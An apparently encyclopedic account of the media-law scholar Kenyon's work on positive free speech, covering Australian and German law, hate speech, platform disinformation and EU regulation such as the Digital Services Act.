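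Even courts that never order a government to act can apply positive free speech when they review legislation. Suppose parliament limits how many newspapers one company may own, and the company sues for violation of its freedom of speech. Judges who recognise only negative free speech may strike the law down, while judges who also recognise positive free speech can ask whether the limit makes public debate more diverse. This role is more modest than ordering spending and easier to accept, since constitutional courts already review legislation.

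The German decisions show that a court can enforce positive duties over a long period, but the German court had considerable advantages, including an express guarantee of broadcasting freedom. Kenyon says the results would have been quite different if the court had not kept to most of its approach for nearly 60 years. A court elsewhere starting now would lack both the text and the accumulated authority.

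### Australian media law

Australia's constitution, for example, has no express guarantee of free speech, but the High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication. In *Lange*, the decision that also reshaped qualified privilege, the court held that the freedom protects what is necessary for representative and responsible government to work effectively. The freedom limits the power of legislatures and gives individuals no right of their own.

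In his 2017 chapter, Kenyon agrees that free speech is not only an individual right, because it also concerns the structure of public communication. But in his view, this does not mean that the freedom can only limit legislation, and the High Court has asserted that claim more than explained it. One cause may be that barristers have given the judges too few foreign examples apart from the American one.

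Kenyon has a point about the reasoning, since a freedom that exists to give voters an informed choice is close to the German idea of free opinion formation and should presumably have some bearing on whether voters can get information. He notes that the court has accepted since 1992 that it might uphold restrictions on political speech that aim to support diversity overall. Requiring such laws would still be a large step beyond permitting them, and he didn't expect the court to take it soon.

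Kenyon saw more immediate prospects in politics. Australian governments regularly propose to merge public broadcasters or relax the limits on commercial media ownership, and they usually treat these proposals as questions of policy. He wanted people to debate them as questions of free speech, and to debate the funding of public media and appointments to their boards in the same way. This would require no new constitutional doctrine, but it would leave the outcome to politicians, and he expected parliament and the executive to protect free speech inadequately on their own.

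### The reach of the idea

*Positive Free Speech* applied the idea well beyond broadcasting. Sally Broughton Micova argued for state-supported media in minority languages. Other contributors wrote about anonymity for parties in court cases, confidentiality clauses in public contracts, and environmental data held by companies. They disagreed about how much equality the freedom requires. Jacob Rowbottom used an ideal of equal access to communicative resources to assess state action, whereas Gibbons defended something closer to a freedom to invite others into a conversation.

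If free speech covers so many subjects, the term could come to describe almost any good policy on information. Kenyon accepts that the positive approach "complicates freedom" but considers the simpler negative account a fiction. Rowbottom suggests setting limits by asking whether an obstacle to speech results from the abuse of concentrated communicative power. Under this test, a media owner shutting out critics would be a free speech problem, but a shy person's reluctance to speak at a public meeting would not.

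The positive approach also affects what the state may prohibit. Kenyon published an article on hate speech in 2022 and returned to the subject in his 2025 chapter. US law forbids most restrictions on hate speech in public debate, while European law requires states to restrict some forms of it. The American scholars Ashutosh Bhagwat and James Weinstein defend the US position on democratic grounds, arguing that banning particular viewpoints denies some citizens an equal part in politics.

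Kenyon questions whether citizens have the autonomy this argument ascribes to them merely because the state does not interfere. If abuse drives members of a minority from public debate, they do not have an equal part in politics. This is a democratic reason for some restrictions, but it doesn't determine which ones. A broad ban could also drive people out of the debate. Eoin Carolan, writing in the 2020 collection about the Irish constitution, proposed judging restrictions by the effect of the disputed expression on public discourse. Courts would need evidence of who had stopped speaking and why, which is as hard to find as evidence of articles that editors never ran.

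## Automated decision-making, platforms and disinformation, 2020 to 2026

Kenyon finished *Democracy of Expression* with support from ADM+S, a centre whose subject is much wider than media law. Automated decision-making means using software to make or steer decisions that people used to make, such as who receives a welfare payment or which stories appear at the top of a news feed. The centre has researchers in the social sciences, humanities and computing from eight Australian universities. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it aims for "responsible, ethical and inclusive" automation and has 230 members and 20 partner organisations. The partners include the ABC, Australia's main public broadcaster, and Google Australia, whose search engine is one of the platforms Kenyon writes about.

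Kenyon is one of the centre's 42 Associate Investigators and is based at its Melbourne node. His Melbourne Law School profile lists him as an "Investigator". In his work on platforms, he cites two of the centre's 22 Chief Investigators, Mark Andrejevic, who wrote *Automated Media*, and James Meese, who wrote *Digital Platforms and the Press*.

Kenyon's main work on these subjects is the chapter "Democratic Freedom of Expression and Disinformation", which he wrote in 2023. The centre's ARC grant (CE200100005) also paid for part of the research. The chapter appeared in *Disinformation, Misinformation, and Democracy* (Krotoszynski, Koltay and Garden, 2025), a collection by legal experts from several democracies.

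### From editors to platforms

Kenyon asks what free speech allows or requires a state to do about disinformation. He uses the word broadly, for misleading as well as false content, whereas many writers reserve it for deliberate lies. He begins his answer with how law and journalism together used to shape public debate.

In the twentieth century the law did only part of that work. Defamation and copyright law restricted some content, and many democracies also had rules to keep the media diverse and independent. But statutes did not dictate which scandal to investigate, what to put on the front page or how strongly to word the headline. Legislators and judges left these choices to what Kenyon calls the journalistic-editorial function, in which journalists and editors select, check and frame content. Defences such as *Reynolds* depended on this function because courts applying them considered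 whether a newspaper had checked its story responsibly.

Kenyon argues that free speech law rested on the assumption that someone was doing the job. He doesn't claim that editors did it well, and notes that the media often discriminated, favoured elites or submitted to commercial and state power.

He illustrates the change with an example from the American legal scholar Larry Kramer. In it, someone in 1965 believes that an extreme political scandal is going unreported, but the scandal is pure fiction. To reach a large audience, this person would have needed a major metropolitan newspaper or one of the three national television networks, and Kramer thinks none of them would have run the story. Supermarket tabloids did publish such stories, but almost nobody took them seriously.

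Today the same person can make a professional-looking video and push it up the search results. Social media companies may spread it because it is good for business. Newspapers and broadcasters would once have stopped the story, but when the video becomes prominent enough they find it hard to ignore, and the story reaches their audiences too.

The example is a thought experiment about one country, and it doesn't show whether more people believe false stories now than in 1965. The same cautious editors could have ignored a true scandal. Kenyon accepts that platforms also help valuable speech find an audience, and that established media sometimes promote disinformation. For the latter, he cites *Network Propaganda* (2018), in which Yochai Benkler and colleagues blamed partisan American media more than social media. If they are right, a government that regulated only platforms would miss much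 of the problem. Kenyon's approach allows for this because it also covers newspapers and broadcasters.

For Kenyon, the important change is in who controls distribution. Newspapers used to print and deliver their own stories and sell the advertising beside them. Now they depend on search and social media companies for much of their audience, and they have lost advertising revenue. These companies choose what to show people in order to make money and strengthen their own position, which may sometimes produce a well-informed public but doesn't have to.

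Platforms also automate most of these choices. Recommender systems rank content for each user, usually by predicting what will hold that person's attention, while moderation systems remove posts or reduce their reach. Platforms cannot review millions of posts a day the way an editor could consider a single article and question the reporter. Kenyon quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who observes that moderation at scale increasingly requires automation even though it involves "precisely the kinds of decisions that should not be automated".

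Kenyon agrees with Gillespie that healthy public debate may need someone to select and rank what people see. But he is troubled that the companies now doing much of this curation have no commitment to democratic debate comparable to the one that journalism had, at least as an ideal.

### The American objection

American law leaves the state little room to respond. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. The leading opinion held that the government has no general power to restrict speech because of its content. It can punish falsehoods only within a few long-established categories, such as fraud and defamation, and even then it must meet further tests, including the actual malice rule from *Sullivan*. The government normally could not punish a made-up report that unnamed officials had rigged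 an election.

Weinstein, who also defends the American position on hate speech, thinks this wording protects too much. According to Kenyon, Weinstein would let the state restrict deliberate lies outside public debate, but would still protect lies about government, science and history. Weinstein argues that the constitution treats citizens as rational participants in public debate, who must judge what they hear for themselves. Robert Post, another American constitutional scholar, makes a similar argument in terms of autonomy. Weinstein also doubts that officials would identify lies fairly during a political fight.

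Kenyon replies, as he does on hate speech, that state restraint alone doesn't make citizens autonomous. He also extends to platforms his argument that the state is always involved. American law lets platforms moderate content almost without restraint, so a company that buries a news story is using a freedom the law gives it.

This only partly answers Post and Weinstein, whose claim is about how the law must treat citizens, not how well informed they are. The law gives people a vote whether or not they have read a manifesto, and evidence that many voters are misled wouldn't change that. But a principle against treating citizens as unfit to judge is mainly a reason not to ban opinions. It is a much weaker objection to a government funding a broadcaster or making a platform explain how it ranks the news, because both measures leave citizens to judge for themselves.

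Post shares some of Kenyon's worry. He wrote in 2023 that a crisis may be developing for democracy if "politically unaccountable algorithms" control speech, and he rejects the assumption that more speech is always better. His chapter in Krotoszynski and colleagues' book begins from the claim that a society's structure depends heavily on how it produces and distributes information. Kenyon and Post disagree about the remedy. As Kenyon reads him, Post looks to the social practices that sustain public debate and still treats free speech itself as a largely negative freedom.

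The fear of government is harder to answer, because even if the state always shapes speech, it doesn't follow that ministers should decide what is true. Kenyon traces the growth of this fear through two editions of Eric Barendt's *Freedom of Speech*. The first, in 1985, discussed three reasons for protecting speech, and the second, in 2005, added suspicion of government as a fourth. Kenyon concedes that people with political or financial power have conflicts of interest about free speech. He also cites Johan Farkas and Jannick Schou, who warn that alarm about "post-truth" politics can serve those who benefit from the status quo and put rule by experts ahead of what voters want.

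Singapore, where Kenyon had studied newspapers, shows that the danger is real. Since 2019, its ministers have been able to order corrections to online statements they consider false, and they used the power against opposition politicians within months.

Kenyon accepts that governments may abuse a duty to support speech, but thinks that relying on negative freedom alone is at least as dangerous now that platforms have so much influence. He offers no way to compare the two dangers, and which is greater probably varies by country. In his earlier work, he made independent courts and strong protection against censorship conditions of positive free speech, which would rule out giving such a duty to many governments.

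### Three European measures

Kenyon finds a different starting point in European human rights law. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must make free speech effective for audiences as well as speakers, which can require them to regulate private companies that obstruct it. Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of rights, because a right held against the state affects relations between private parties.

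Kenyon uses three EU measures as examples. He has substantial doubts about how well they will work, and he is more interested in the model of free speech behind them than in their exact wording.

The most important is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content, harm to fundamental rights (including media freedom and pluralism), and negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public security and public health. They must also examine how their recommender, moderation and advertising systems contribute to these risks. The Act's articles don't mention disinformation, but its preamble does repeatedly, and Kenyon has no doubt that the listed risks include it.

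Article 35 then requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks they have found, with particular attention to fundamental rights. They might change their platforms' design, their terms of service or how they rank content.

Suppose Kramer's false scandal spreads across a large video platform in the week before an election. In the United States, the company could choose how to respond. Under the DSA, it should already have considered whether its recommender system promotes such stories and acted to reduce the problem, perhaps by slowing the spread of unverified posts. No official has to declare the story false, and its author can still publish it. Because the duty concerns the system, it fits Kenyon's view that a state can respond to disinformation without banning particular statements.

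The first draft of Article 34 covered effects on elections only where someone had intentionally manipulated the service. Legislators dropped that requirement from the final version, so a company must also consider harm from the normal operation of its own systems.

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X (formerly Twitter) to pay €120 million. The case concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it did not settle how much Articles 34 and 35 can require of platforms.

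The European Media Freedom Act is closer to Kenyon's older concerns. It recognises a right to receive a plurality of news, protects the independence of public broadcasters, and requires very large platforms to hold a "meaningful and effective dialogue" with a media organisation whose content they often restrict. Kenyon, writing when the Act was still a proposal, noted that it arguably covered matters that belong to the member states. He also noted that the EU had framed it around the internal market, an awkward basis for media freedom given that French and German courts have refused to treat that freedom as a market question. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and most of it has applied since August 2025.

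The Code of Practice on Disinformation is much more detailed. The 2022 version runs to 20,000 words, with 44 commitments and more than 100 measures. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to cut off advertising money to disinformation and to label political advertisements clearly. They also promise to limit the viral spread of disinformation, for example by making "authoritative information" more prominent, but the Code doesn't specify what makes information authoritative.

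Signing was voluntary, and the Commission could not enforce the Code or expel a company that ignored it. Twitter left in 2023. In February 2025, the Commission endorsed the Code as a code of conduct under the DSA, and the change took effect that July. Membership is still voluntary, but a very large platform can now cite compliance as evidence that it has reduced its risks, as Kenyon had expected.

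### Who decides what is true

Under the DSA and the Code, platforms initially decide what counts as disinformation, often with help from fact-checking organisations. Regulators and courts may overrule them later. This limits governments' role in judging what is true, but it gives companies a task that free speech law used to leave to journalists.

It is also unclear what standard they should use. Kenyon draws on Paolo Cavaliere, who compared how European courts treat falsehood in journalism and in advertising. In journalism cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the reporter followed professional practice. A newspaper that reported a minister's bribe after careful checks might be protected even if the story later proved false, much as it would have been under *Reynolds*. In advertising cases, the test is whether the material misleads people, and taking care is no defence.

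Cavaliere thinks the DSA and the Code are closer to the advertising standard, although the human rights court requires the journalistic one for political speech. The choice of standard could decide what happens to the bribery story. A platform that checked only whether the story was misleading might demote careful reporting because it contained a mistake. Judging the reporter's methods would require the platform to investigate each article, which it can't do at scale. Kenyon suggests that fact-checkers might ease the conflict if they work like journalists. That would restore part of the editorial function, but only for a small share of what platforms distribute.

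European judges are reluctant to settle questions of truth themselves. Kenyon notes that the Holocaust is the only historical fact that the European Court of Human Rights clearly protects against denial. Irini Katsirea, whom he cites, thinks a general crime of publishing false news would probably conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Discretion and business models

Kenyon mainly criticises these measures for leaving too much to the companies they regulate. A platform assesses its own risks and chooses its own remedies, and it has a strong incentive to interpret both narrowly. Independent auditors must check the results, but they may confirm only that an assessment took place, without judging its quality. A company that looks only at its own systems may also miss dangers that extend across several services, as when a story starts on one platform, rises in another's search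 results and then appears on television.

The duty to protect fundamental rights while reducing risk is also difficult to meet, because demoting a doubtful story may help voters but harm an honest author. Kenyon says a few words in Article 35 of the DSA obscure most of this conflict, and he expects years of litigation over what they mean. He adds that companies used to American ideas of individual rights may be poorly placed to weigh the interests of the public as a whole, and he cites other scholars' concern that the Commission has little experience with free speech. He warns that very little may happen as a result.

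Kenyon sees the measures' central weakness as that none of them challenges the way platforms make money. Companies still collect data about their users, compete for their attention and sell that attention to advertisers. If free speech includes freedom from market domination, as European courts have often held, it is hard to see how rules that accept commercial control of distribution can secure it. He agrees with the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who points out that European countries created public broadcasters because they judged that a wholly private system could not serve the public, however well regulated.

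This criticism follows from his theory, but he doesn't develop an alternative in the chapter. A public broadcaster is a familiar institution with a budget and a charter, but a public social network or search engine would have to attract people who already use other services, and a state that ran one would control the ranking of its citizens' political speech. Kenyon's case for the European approach is therefore limited. He thinks companies should be accountable for how they distribute content, but he calls the present laws an initial attempt that others should improve on.

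He returned to journalism's changed role in "Regulating Opinion Power", a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Media Law and Policy in Europe* (2026). Opinion power, a translation of the German *Meinungsmacht*, is the power to influence what the public thinks. German broadcasting law has long been designed to stop anyone from accumulating too much of it.

Kenyon also planned a handbook on freedom of expression and democracy with the French scholars Charles Girard and Pierre Auriel, which was to include his own chapter on the European Court of Human Rights. There is no sign that it has appeared. Tilburg University's research portal lists *Online content moderation and democracy* (2024) as a chapter in press for what seems to be the same book, though the book's title is slightly different and only Girard and Auriel are listed as editors.

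### Artificial intelligence in his work

Kenyon writes about AI mainly as a means of distribution. Recommender systems and automated moderation are central to the 2025 chapter because they now do much of the selecting that editors once did. He cites a paper on how AI systems recommend music when he argues that pluralism matters in culture too.

Kenyon pays much less attention to machine-generated content. He mentions large language models once, in a list of topics that others discuss when writing about disinformation. The EU's AI Act appears only in footnotes, one of which describes a 2023 proposal to classify the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk AI. This would have brought extra duties, but legislators left it out of the final Act. None of the works highlighted in his University of Melbourne directory entry has generative AI in its title.
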